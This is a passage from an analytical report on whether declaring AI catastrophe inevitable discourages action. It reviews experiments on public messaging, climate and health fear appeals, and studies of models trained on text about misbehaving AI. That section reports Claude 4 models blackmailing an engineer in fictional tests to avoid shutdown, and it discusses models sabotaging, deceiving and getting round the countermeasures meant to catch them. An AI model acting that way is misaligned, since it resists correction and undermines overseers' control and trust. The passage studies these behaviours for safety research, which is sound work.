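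These correlations rest on few data points. With 15 combinations, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.47 to 0.55, and the interval is wider with eight strategies, so the experiments could have missed a moderate link. But the results do show that it is unsafe to assume one. A talk that raises an audience's estimate of the risk by six points may make them more active, make them less active or have no effect on how active they are.

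Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, found that opinion and action moved in opposite directions. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read one of three statements by an imaginary politician about automation, AI and jobs, and the rest read nothing. The optimistic politician expected new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one expected fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two. People then said whether politicians should intervene, gave their reasons, and said whether they would sign any of three petitions.

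The table gives the change in percentage points compared with people who read no statement.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a concern | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The balanced statement made people more likely to want intervention but less willing to sign anything. According to the paper's subtitle, politicising AI reduces the potential for mobilisation, but this holds only for the optimistic and balanced statements. The pessimistic statement changed opinions most and had no significant effect on willingness to sign. That is mildly good news for people who give pessimistic warnings, although a survey of this size could easily have missed a fall of one or two points.

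The fall in willingness to sign after the optimistic statement looks like the complacency of campaign supporters who expect plenty of others to join, but complacency does not obviously explain why the balanced statement had the same effect. Willingness fell mainly among people who had no clear view beforehand of AI's effect on jobs, so they may just have become less sure which petition they agreed with.

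About 43% of the sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did so on the petition website, and the researchers could not link those signatures to the statements people had read. When they surveyed 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared. Reading one message once probably does little lasting good or harm. Hearing the same message for years might have a different effect, but this experiment didn't test that.

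ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy* describes an experiment by researchers in Munich and Vienna. They asked 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States to imagine either a future in which AI destroys more jobs than it creates or one in which it creates more than it destroys. People who imagined the job losses trusted democratic institutions less and were less willing to engage politically with the future of AI.

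These researchers compared a bad future with a good one, so their result doesn't show whether the bad one made people withdraw or the good one encouraged them. Either way, it is hard to reconcile with Battiston and colleagues' finding that optimism reduced people's willingness to act and pessimism had no clear effect. The studies measured different things, since signing a petition is only one way to engage politically. More importantly for fatalism, the pessimistic politician promised to do something about the job losses, while the people in Britain and America simply imagined a future in which they happen. If this explains the results, bad news does less harm when it comes with a promise to act.

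### Telling people that it is too late

The message about a future with fewer jobs came closest to fatalism, because it presented a bad outcome as what will happen. But it resembled fatalism only loosely, since people can expect AI to destroy jobs and still think that governments could tax the companies responsible or retrain the workers. Armin Granulo, one of the Munich researchers, suggests telling people that democratic choices can still shape AI's path. This is a sensible idea, but his team didn't test it, because they only compared a good future with a bad one. A test would need to vary whether people are told that the future can still be changed.

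Such an experiment would keep the danger the same in every message and vary only what each says people can do about it. All the messages could say that humanity has a 5% chance of keeping control of AI on its present course. One would add that an international halt could raise the chance, another that prevention has failed but preparation could still limit the damage, and another that nothing anyone does will make any difference. A control group would read about something unrelated. If people who read the fatalist message signed fewer petitions than people who read about the halt, hopelessness would be the likely cause, since both groups had read the same estimate. Responses to the preparation message would show whether people can accept that prevention has failed without giving up on everything else.

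With four groups, the experiment would need about 15,000 to 17,000 people, which is not much more than Hackenburg and colleagues recruited. In the survey by Battiston and colleagues, 45% of people who read no statement were willing to sign a petition. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point fall from that level, researchers would need about 4,300 people in each group. If they counted actual signatures instead, they would need about 3,800 in each group to detect a fall from 3% to 2%.

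Even a large sample of the general public might contain too few of the people who matter most, those who already intend to help. The safety project in the earlier example failed because committed researchers left it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support a petition, but produced signatures mainly among those who did. Fatalism might also have its largest effect on existing supporters, by stopping them from acting. Researchers would therefore need to recruit campaigners, safety researchers and students considering the field, and record what they do over the following months.

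Survey participants also read the message privately, so a survey would miss the damage a public announcement does when people expect each other to give up. To detect that damage, researchers would have to tell some participants that many others had read the same message, and ask how many of those others they expected to keep trying.

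## Experiments on fear and hopelessness in climate and health messages

A test of fatalism about AI would have to separate how large the danger seems from whether people think they can avert it. Health campaigners have used this distinction for decades. A poster against smoking can make lung cancer look more or less terrible, and it can separately make quitting look easy or hopeless. Studies of AI messages mostly change both perceptions at once, so research on health and climate change is a better guide to which one causes harm.

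### Threat and efficacy

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, now one of the most widely used theories of frightening messages. In this model, people first judge the threat, meaning how serious a danger is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they go on to judge efficacy, which is whether the recommended action works and whether they are able to take it. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative*, a trial of messages about alcohol, describes the two processes that can follow:

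- In "danger control", people who think they can do something about the threat take the protective action.
- In "fear control", people who think they can't do anything about it try to get rid of the fear instead, for example by avoiding the subject or denying the danger.

Janis and Feshbach had described reactions of the second kind in 1953. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, they found that anxious listeners stopped paying attention, became hostile to the speaker, or forgot and played down what they had heard.

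A declaration that control of AI is already lost combines the greatest possible threat with no efficacy at all, so Witte's model predicts that it will fail, but by causing denial rather than despair. *Motivated by worry, burdened by hopelessness* (2026) describes people who are hopeless about climate change as believing that the stakes are high and seeing no way to change the outcome. New evidence of danger might persuade someone who had denied it, but it would only confirm what a hopeless person already believes.

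Efficacy also has two parts, which the psychologist Albert Bandura distinguished. *Outcome expectancies moderate the association between worry about climate change* calls them personal efficacy, the belief that one can perform an action, and outcome expectancy, the belief that the action will achieve something. A smoker may be sure that quitting would protect her but doubt that she can quit. Someone who turns down the heating to save the climate can do so easily but may think it pointless. Fatalism about AI mainly concerns outcome expectancy.

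### Whether frightening messages backfire

Two large reviews give different impressions of the risks of frightening people. Witte and Mike Allen, in *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (2000), concluded that strong fear changed behaviour most when the message also conveyed high efficacy, and that strong fear with low efficacy produced the most defensive reactions. Tannenbaum and colleagues, in *Appealing to Fear* (2015), combined 127 papers and found that frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. At that size, about 61% of people who saw a message would score above the average for people who didn't. Adding a statement about efficacy made the effect larger, but the team found no circumstances in which the messages backfired.

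The reviews conflict less than they seem to, because people can react defensively to a warning about smoking and still smoke fewer cigarettes. The bigger problem in applying the reviews to fatalism is that a message that leaves out efficacy is very different from one that denies it. People who see a picture of a diseased lung already know that they could quit. Health campaigns have no reason to tell smokers that quitting is useless, so these averages probably include few fatalist messages, if any.

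The wider dispute over fear appeals also continues. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favour frightening messages, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they don't work. Some researchers think they work only in very rare cases. The dispute is hard to settle partly because few experiments record what people do afterwards. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the 54 measured behaviour, and it found that adding fear to a flipchart made no difference to how many people had a tetanus vaccination.

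### Gloomy climate messages in 63 countries

The largest test of gloomy messages measured behaviour as well as attitudes. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 messages or exercises, or to a literary passage as a control. One of the 11 used "doom and gloom" about the consequences of climate change to provoke negative emotions. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes, and said whether they would share a fact about climate on social media. Finally, they could have up to eight real trees planted by completing up to eight pages of a tedious number-spotting task.

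| Outcome | Effect of the gloomy message |
|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | No clear effect |
| Support for climate policies | No clear effect on average, but a fall among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate |
| Willingness to share the fact | Up 12.1%, the largest rise of any message |
| Trees earned | Fewer |

The gloomy message made people more willing to share a remedy, the fact that giving up meat and dairy at two meals out of three could cut food-related emissions by 60%. The rise in sharing therefore doesn't show that gloom spreads.

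The fall in tree planting looks more like fatalism. Members of the team suggested in Scientific American that individual actions might seem futile to someone just reminded of the enormous stakes. But several cheerful exercises also reduced tree planting, including an appeal to work together and a letter to a member of a future generation. The exercises that reduced it took the longest, and people may have run out of patience before the last task. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some of the reductions remained, while five other interventions now appeared to increase planting.

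A second task supports the explanation about patience. Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, gave it to 3,055 of the participants, in six of the countries. On each turn, participants chose between resting for ten seconds and clicking boxes for ten seconds to earn more for a charity, so working took no longer than resting. Only two interventions consistently increased effort for the climate: presenting climate action as patriotic and making climate change feel less distant. The latter intervention had seemed to reduce tree planting in the first task, which suggests that the tree task partly measured tiredness. The gloomy message didn't consistently increase effort, but this is a much smaller fault than destroying effort would be.

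### Vivid futures

Some communicators hope that showing people a future in detail will move them more than statistics do. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this on 1,654 American parents in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026). Each parent read about two versions of 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it hadn't. The researchers assigned a third of the parents to read a factual report, a third to read an AI-written letter in the voice of a stranger living in 2050, and a third to read a similar letter in the voice of their own child.

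The letters made parents feel more for people living in 2050 but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations to a tree-planting charity. The letters also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's. Parents who thought the good future more likely also tended to support climate policy more, so discouragement may have offset the support the letters gained through sympathy. Powdthavee and colleagues had not planned this part of the analysis in advance and treat it cautiously.

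The analysis also kept only parents who opened both futures, which left 659 in the report group but 515 and 480 in the two letter groups. If the groups started out equal in size, about 82% of the report group stayed in, compared with about 60% of the smaller letter group. The parents who finished their child's letter may differ from those who finished a report, which weakens the comparison.

Making people more hopeful may not change what they plan to do. In a trial with 932 adolescents, *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* (2025), a positive video improved six of 11 measures of hope, a neutral one improved two and a negative one none. The videos made no significant difference to what the adolescents intended to do.

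### People who think climate change is unstoppable

None of these messages included the claim that it was too late, but researchers have surveyed people about whether they believe it is. *Unstoppable climate change?* (Mayer and Smith, 2019) analysed two surveys of more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. People who saw climate change as dangerous were more likely to have changed their behaviour and to be willing to pay to address it. Both were less common among people who believed it was unstoppable.

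This survey correlation is what one would expect if fatalism stops people from acting, but it doesn't show which causes which. Some writers still treat the matter as settled. *I have no future* (2025), a comment article, calls the belief that it is too late dangerous because it produces despair that undermines action. The cause could also run the other way, since someone who doesn't want to pay higher fuel taxes has a motive to decide that they would achieve nothing. Or distrust of government could produce both attitudes, because someone who expects officials to waste the money will be reluctant to pay and doubtful that anyone will solve the problem. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change the belief themselves and see whether behaviour changes.

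### Changing the belief that effort works

*Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 3,610 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers showed some participants experts' highest estimate of how infectious the virus was, showed others the lowest, and compared both groups with a control group. Most participants had greatly overestimated the infectiousness, and the information partly corrected them. The more infectious people believed the virus to be, the less willing they were to take precautions, a pattern the researchers called the "fatalism effect".

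A simple calculation shows how fatalism could be rational. Suppose someone will meet ten infected people over the winter, or five if she takes precautions.

| Chance of infection at each meeting | Infected without precautions | Infected with precautions | Benefit of precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 4.9% | 4.7 points |
| 10% | 65.1% | 41.0% | 24.2 points |
| 50% | 99.9% | 96.9% | 3.0 points |

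Precautions are most useful when the danger is moderate. If a virus is very infectious, a person will probably catch it even if she takes precautions. A warning that raises her estimate of the risk from 1% to 10% therefore gives her a stronger reason to be careful, but one that raises it from 10% to 50% removes most of that reason. This may be why frightening messages usually work but failed in this experiment, where most people already thought the virus was much more infectious than it was.

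The pandemic experiment also complicates Witte's model, because the size of the threat itself seems to have made precautions look useless, even though no one said they were. Campaigners often treat threat and efficacy as separate, and add a hopeful sentence to a terrifying message. A speaker who stresses how far superhuman AI would outmatch its operators could likewise make precautions look useless to people who already fear it, even if he ends with a list of things to do.

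An earlier experiment tried to lower people's sense of efficacy directly. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Individualist–Collectivist Differences in Climate Change Inaction*, had 98 students in Nanjing read that climate change is inherently intractable, meaning that isolated individuals cannot fix it. Another 83 students read a neutral description of environmental problems. The first group was less willing to take steps such as eating less meat or running the washing machine only when full. The difference was 0.73 standard deviations, two and a half times the average effect of a frightening message.

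This result is weaker than it looks. The first group's ratings of how intractable climate change is, on a scale from 4 to 16, have a reported average of 14.5 and a standard deviation of 5.58. This is impossible, because with that average the standard deviation could hardly exceed 4. The two groups were also equal in size at the start, according to the paper, so 16 of the 17 students who dropped out must have come from the neutral group. Even if the result is sound, it concerns the effect of reading that one person's efforts achieve little, not that it is too late to act. The claim the students read is true of climate change at any date and leaves open what governments could do.

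In *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, published in July 2026, O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden showed 521 British adults an imitation social media feed containing four doom-laden climate headlines, four ordinary ones and four on other subjects. About half the participants had first watched a short video about emotional manipulation in headlines, with examples such as replacing "climate crisis" with "climate apocalypse". The rest had watched a video about drawing.

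People who watched the drawing video rated the doom headlines 4.4 out of 7 for manipulativeness and the ordinary ones 3.3. The warning video raised the rating for doom headlines to 5.3 and left the rating for ordinary headlines unchanged. It also made people dislike and flag the doom headlines more often and share them less. So a short lesson can make people more suspicious of doom headlines without making them more suspicious of climate news in general, and it worked on both the left and the right.

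O'Boyle and colleagues also found that people who thought the doom headlines more manipulative were less inclined to cut their own emissions. For each extra point of perceived manipulation, their intention to do so was 0.13 points lower on a five-point scale. The researchers took this as a sign that doom messages may undermine action. But everyone in the study saw the doom headlines, so it can't show whether the headlines changed people's intentions.

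Their own experiment gives a reason to doubt that interpretation. The video raised perceived manipulation by 0.94 points. If feeling manipulated reduced intentions at the rate they found, the video should have lowered intentions by about 0.12, yet intentions averaged 3.32 with the video and 3.28 without it. The video could have had some other benefit that made up the difference, but it is more likely that people who care less about the climate are quicker to call such headlines manipulative. Right-leaning participants, for instance, rated even the ordinary headlines 4.0 for manipulation, while left-leaning participants rated them 2.7.

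The experiments give some support to the idea that people do less when they think their efforts are useless. The best evidence is the pandemic study, though it measured willingness rather than behaviour. The evidence that gloomy language alone makes people give up is much weaker.

### From climate to AI

Smokers can quit and drivers can take the bus, but hardly anyone can make AI safer by changing their own habits. Most people can affect its development only through institutions, by voting, campaigning or giving money, so they need to believe both that institutions will respond to them and that the response will work. Someone may lose heart because they think a treaty would keep AI under control but governments will never sign one, or because they think governments would sign one and it would fail.

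*Has the COVID-19 pandemic strengthened confidence in managing the climate crisis?* distinguishes self-efficacy from collective efficacy, the belief that a group can achieve its goal, and from participatory efficacy, the belief that one's own part adds to what the group achieves. In the campaign that needed 61 of 101 supporters, someone who expected 90 others to join had high collective efficacy but no participatory efficacy. Experiments on climate hope often try to raise collective efficacy. *Hopium or empowering hope?* sorted 33 attempts to raise people's hope and found that the most common method, used in 12, was to convey that society can address the problem, for example by describing new policies or showing pictures of marches. A message about AI could do the same by describing safety laws or past arms treaties.

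The results for policy support and donations are therefore more relevant to AI than the results for laundry and meat. The gloomy message and the letters did little harm to either on average, but the gloomy message reduced policy support among people who weren't convinced about climate change. A similar message about AI might have the same effect on a sceptical audience.

Climate change is also a matter of degree, since people can limit further warming no matter how much has already happened. A communicator can therefore answer "it's too late" by asking "too late for what?" The same answer works for a partial loss of control over AI, but it would not work after a point of no return. Nobody has tested how people respond to a danger that might have such a point at an unknown date.

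The comparison with health is closer for the few people who can act directly on AI risk, as a smoker can on their own health. An engineer at an AI company can refuse to release an unsafe system, and a safety researcher can choose what to work on. A belief that their work is useless could change what they do the same day. But the participants in these experiments were mostly members of the public, students and parents, for whom giving up meant planting fewer trees or keeping a small sum instead of donating it, not leaving a career.

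## Experiments on AI models trained on predictions of AI disaster

A prediction that people will lose control of AI could also come true because AI models learn from it. Language models are trained on huge amounts of text, some of which says that AI systems will deceive people, resist being switched off and escape. A model that learns from this text may come to behave as it describes, even if every safety researcher ignores the prediction and keeps working.

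In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection, mostly from the internet, and so learns to write in the voice of many different characters. Developers then use post-training to make one helpful character the default. If a situation not covered in post-training looks like the opening of a story about a rogue AI, the model may continue as such stories usually do.

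Alex Turner (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, called on researchers to test this idea, known as "self-fulfilling misalignment". (A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers did not intend.) Some suggestive evidence already existed. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a model that learned from separate sentences that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When told in a prompt that it was Latent's AI, the model replied in German, having picked up the behaviour from a description without seeing an example. Even so, Turner told Transformer that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

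### A controlled test

*Alignment Pretraining* was the first controlled study, by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026). They trained several models on about 550 billion tokens each (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word) and varied only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000, which removed about 9% of the pretraining text. Other models learned from the ordinary text plus artificial news stories, research papers, film plots and other documents in which an AI faces a choice and behaves badly or well. In the main versions, these documents made up about 1% of the total.

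The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, the model must design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. Each model's score is the share of questions on which it picks the misaligned answer. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to test whether any effect extended to situations the documents didn't cover.

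| Change to the training text | Covered questions | Held-back questions | Covered questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% | 41% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Badly behaved AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Badly behaved AI added at the end | 74% | 68% | 48% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 12% |
| Well-behaved AI added at the end | 1% | 1% | 14% |

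The scores after post-training were measured with a prompt that told the model it was an AI assistant. When the prompt also told it to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with no change scored 34% and the one with good examples throughout scored 9%.

Good examples had a large effect, which also appeared on the held-back questions and mostly remained after post-training. The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. Adding them throughout raised the score from 45% to 51%, but random guessing would score 50%, so this model had learned no clear preference for the misaligned answer. On the held-back questions they made no difference. Because training is expensive, Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the six-point rise could be chance. Their error bars cover variation in question wording but not between training runs.

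After post-training, the model trained on bad examples throughout pretraining did better than the one with no added text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. But when the bad examples made up half the text in a short final stage of pretraining, the model scored 74% before post-training and still scored 48% afterwards. An essay on a website is normally one page among billions in the main stage, which is more like the harmless case. But developers choose the text for the last stages more carefully, and they might well include research papers on AI safety.

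The filtered model gives the best indication of how existing writing about AI affects models. Removing that writing cut the score from 45% to 31%, so it may do some harm. But the filter removed neutral and friendly discussion of AI as well as warnings and AI villains, and the study can't show which of these caused the 14-point difference.

The models were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), and choosing between two written answers is very different from acting in the world. The effect of examples of good AI behavior may depend on how closely they match the test. When Tice and colleagues added classic fiction rewritten to include kind AI characters, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a loyal AI companion, it worked far less well than documents about the kinds of choices in the questions.

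### Tests on larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model the company released in 2025. One version was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on 230,000 about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither set. All three were then trained in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but received no safety training.

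On the original questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. The gaps mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. On five of seven conversational tests, the versions trained on good and bad examples scored about the same. The version trained on good examples did better on a blackmail test, but the version trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. When the models carried out tasks as agents, the average scores of the three versions did not differ significantly. OpenAI describes these as early negative results.

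In conversation, the model behaved at least as well after training on either set of documents as it did without them. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about AI behaviour, whether good or bad, may make the difference between good and bad conduct more salient to a model, which then learns good conduct faster. This would also explain why bad examples seemed to help the smaller models after post-training. If OpenAI is right, some warnings about AI could make models slightly safer. But the documents may instead have made the models better at recognising tests, or there may have been too few of them to have much effect.

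Anthropic had more success with examples of AIs behaving well. In fictional tests, its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that safety training had not covered such situations, so the models acted as pretraining had taught them to expect an AI to act. One clue was that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. The researchers then trained models on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. In the best case, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through further training.

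The Anthropic documents explained why an AI should act in a certain way, while OpenAI used short fictional scenarios. Anthropic also gave its models safety training afterwards, a step OpenAI deliberately left out. That step may matter a great deal, because Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical safety training can end up with different values if they are first trained on different descriptions of how they should behave. Text about AI may therefore work mainly by changing what a model learns from later training.

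Anthropic went further in public, saying it believed the blackmail originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a critical post whose title uses a term for ideas that make themselves real, objects that the research doesn't establish this. A model might have learned blackmail from stories about disgruntled human employees, or followed heavy hints in a contrived scenario, and training on many good stories could have suppressed the behavior in either case. One reader replied that the experiment does show that expectations from pretraining matter, which makes Anthropic's explanation plausible.

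The reader is right that portrayals of evil AI could plausibly lead a model to blackmail people, but the critic has the stronger argument about whether this has been proved. A remedy can work without revealing the cause of a problem, just as aspirin cures headaches that a lack of aspirin did not cause. To test the claim, a company would have to remove those portrayals from a large model's training text and see whether the model blackmailed people less often.

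### Statements that it is already too late

These experiments varied how AI systems behave in the training text, but none varied whether the text said people had already lost control, so any effect of such declarations on models is an inference. An effect is most plausible when an article supports its claim that control is lost by describing AIs that lie to their operators and escape, because these descriptions resemble the bad examples in the experiments. A bare statement that nobody can do anything describes people, so it gives a model no AI behaviour to copy.

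A model trained on many statements that control is already lost might also tell users that safety work is pointless, or put less effort into safety research when asked to help with it. Researchers could test this by writing two sets of documents in which the same AI escapes in the same way, but the engineers recover control in one set and give up in the other. If models trained on the two sets behaved differently, the message that control is lost would be the likely cause.

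Quantity is another reason for doubt. In their main experiments, Tice and colleagues added 5.5 billion tokens to a model's training data, equivalent to about two million essays of 2,000 words. One such essay would make up about one part in four billion of a ten-trillion-token collection. Novels, films and decades of discussion about them contribute far more, and Turner himself doubts that pessimists could make a difference by censoring themselves.

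A small amount of text can still matter if it is distinctive. According to Transformer, Anthropic reported that during training Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from one of the company's own studies, probably because it had learned from the study's published transcripts. Those transcripts showed in detail how a particular character behaves in a particular kind of test. An opinion piece saying that humanity is doomed is much less specific, and it repeats what thousands of others have said.

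### Changing what models read

Developers can remove text about dangerous AI, label it, or outweigh it with good examples. In the small models, adding good examples worked much better than filtering, and doing both was hardly better than adding good examples alone (11% against 12% after post-training). Adding good examples is also easier, because developers don't have to find every bad example first, but it lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

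Labelling means marking stories about harmful AI as bad during pretraining and teaching the model not to draw on them. Transformer reports that filtering works only if it catches roughly 90% of the problem text, whereas a model can learn from labelled examples to recognise similar unlabelled ones. Filtering one document at a time can also miss text like the two sentences in the Pangolin example, neither of which would look suspicious alone. Qureshi, summarising an interview with a researcher who studies such effects, reports that models can combine harmless clues into a much broader character.

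Filtering could also make models less useful for safety. A reader of Turner's essay wanted to use slightly superhuman AI to help align much stronger systems, and couldn't see how it would help without knowing how alignment fails. The reader also expected a sufficiently capable AI to discover the advantages of deception for itself. Turner answered that knowing about deception is different from being inclined to deceive, and that training on claims that AI deceives might strengthen the inclination. The distinction is fair, but the experiments can't show whether the inclination would still matter in a system far more capable than those tested.

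There is a better case for removing descriptions of the methods researchers use to catch misbehaving models. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* proposed this to keep models from learning about the countermeasures meant to catch them. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that a model without this information would have to work out for itself how to get round security, and would be more likely to make a mistake that people notice. This argument does not depend on models imitating the villains they read about.

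### Writing less about failure

Some people would rather reduce the amount of such text. *Consider keeping your threat models private* discusses sending new accounts of how AI might go wrong only to the people best placed to act on them. It acknowledges that researchers outside the major organisations would then know less about the most serious risks, and that everyone would lose the benefit of public criticism.

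Daniel Kokotajlo asked Turner to make clear that people should not have kept quiet about misalignment, and the essay now carries a notice telling readers to intervene on AI training and not on human conversations. Another reader defended past warnings by considering three possibilities:

- Ordinary human writing cannot make an AI misaligned, so the warnings wasted time but did no harm.
- Ordinary human writing can make an AI misaligned, so developers needed the warnings to find out.
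- Ordinary human writing is safe except for the warnings themselves, so it would have been better not to publish them.

Only the third makes the warnings a mistake, and the reader pointed out that *2001: A Space Odyssey* had already ruled out a collection with no misaligned AI in it. The argument is a good defence of having raised the subject, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to publish another article, since developers already know about the danger.

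Blaming writers also shifts responsibility away from the companies. Futurism's *Blame Game* accused Anthropic of doing this when the company traced the blackmail to the internet. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* argues that the fault would lie with a company that knowingly trained on dangerous text, and warns that the theory could pressure critics into silence. The post also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called doomerism "both a false and self-fulfilling belief" in January 2026, and treats this as a reference to training data. He could equally have meant that despair stops people from trying.

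Even if writing about AI disaster turns out to have a large effect on models, not publishing it is a poor remedy, because developers can filter, label or outweigh it in training data while people remain free to read it. A report that a model has evaded its monitors may help engineers fix the problem. Another announcement that all is lost doesn't help them, but nobody has shown that it affects models, so the case for not writing it rests on its effect on people.

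## The public record: how researchers and campaigners have spoken about lateness

The experiments on people lasted minutes or weeks, and few participants had any special stake in AI safety. The public record shows what some researchers have done while believing for years that humanity will probably lose control of AI.

### From research to campaigning

Yudkowsky and two others founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and it has abandoned several plans since then without closing. It first aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided the assumption was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to making such AI safe. In 2017 it began an ambitious programme of technical research. Soares wrote in December 2020 that the programme had "largely failed", and a year later Yudkowsky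 wrote that he couldn't see a way out through hard work alone. He published his "Death With Dignity" post in April 2022.

In 2023 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, explained that MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve the technical problem in time. It had also become somewhat more hopeful about politics, because the public and officials were taking the danger more seriously than it had expected. At a US Senate forum Bourgon attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

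Bourgon wrote that the policy efforts in MIRI's new plan seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. Someone who is gloomy about every plan can still have a clear reason to work on the best one, because choosing between plans only requires ranking them. If governments refused to halt development, MIRI's second-best aim was for them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to shut down dangerous projects later.

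The change may have had a downside. One reader of the announcement predicted that MIRI would fail to influence politics but would succeed in putting people off technical research, as happened with the safety project in the earlier example. Nobody has counted how many researchers, if any, MIRI's verdict discouraged. Someone at MIRI also disagreed with the new strategy. They expected little from regulation in the next one to three years and more from research that could persuade company leaders and governments' scientific advisers.

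In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses anything like current methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans. They add that "the default outcome is lethal, but the situation is not hopeless", because superintelligence doesn't exist yet and people can still prevent it.

How much hope this leaves depends on how likely the reader thinks governments are to ban the technology. Suppose two readers are both 99% sure of the book's main claim. The first thinks there is a 40% chance of a lasting worldwide ban, so she gives humanity about a 41% chance of survival. The second thinks a ban is impossible and gives humanity a 1% chance, so only the first has an obvious reason to campaign.

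MIRI's finances don't look like those of an organisation that has given up. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and finish the year with $10 million in reserve. That December it was running its first fundraiser in six years, aiming to raise $6 million so that its reserves would cover two years of spending at about $8 million a year. In 2026 it planned to produce less new material and give more help to others raising the alarm, while a second team worked out the details of treaties and laws. It also wanted someone to measure which of its messages work. So far its evidence that the book has influenced politicians comes mostly from members of Congress telling it so, and it admits it doesn't know how far this will lead to action.

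### The warnings of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, which made their models more capable. In a thread on X, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes the thread at length. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade.

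Coxon had worried about superintelligence for years without doing much about it. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he assumed that governments would coordinate to slow development if they ever needed to, and a friend who urged him to leave pretraining couldn't persuade him. He was like a supporter who stays home because she expects others to join the campaign. He seems to have acted because he lost confidence that governments would coordinate.

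He gave several dates, which are easier to reconcile if one separates extinction from loss of control. He told CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now", because current models aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people at that level. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. If everyone then died by the end of the decade, the point of no return might come a year or more before most of the harm. That distinction doesn't explain his statement, quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Not AI doom* (2026), that without a slowdown there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the next two years".

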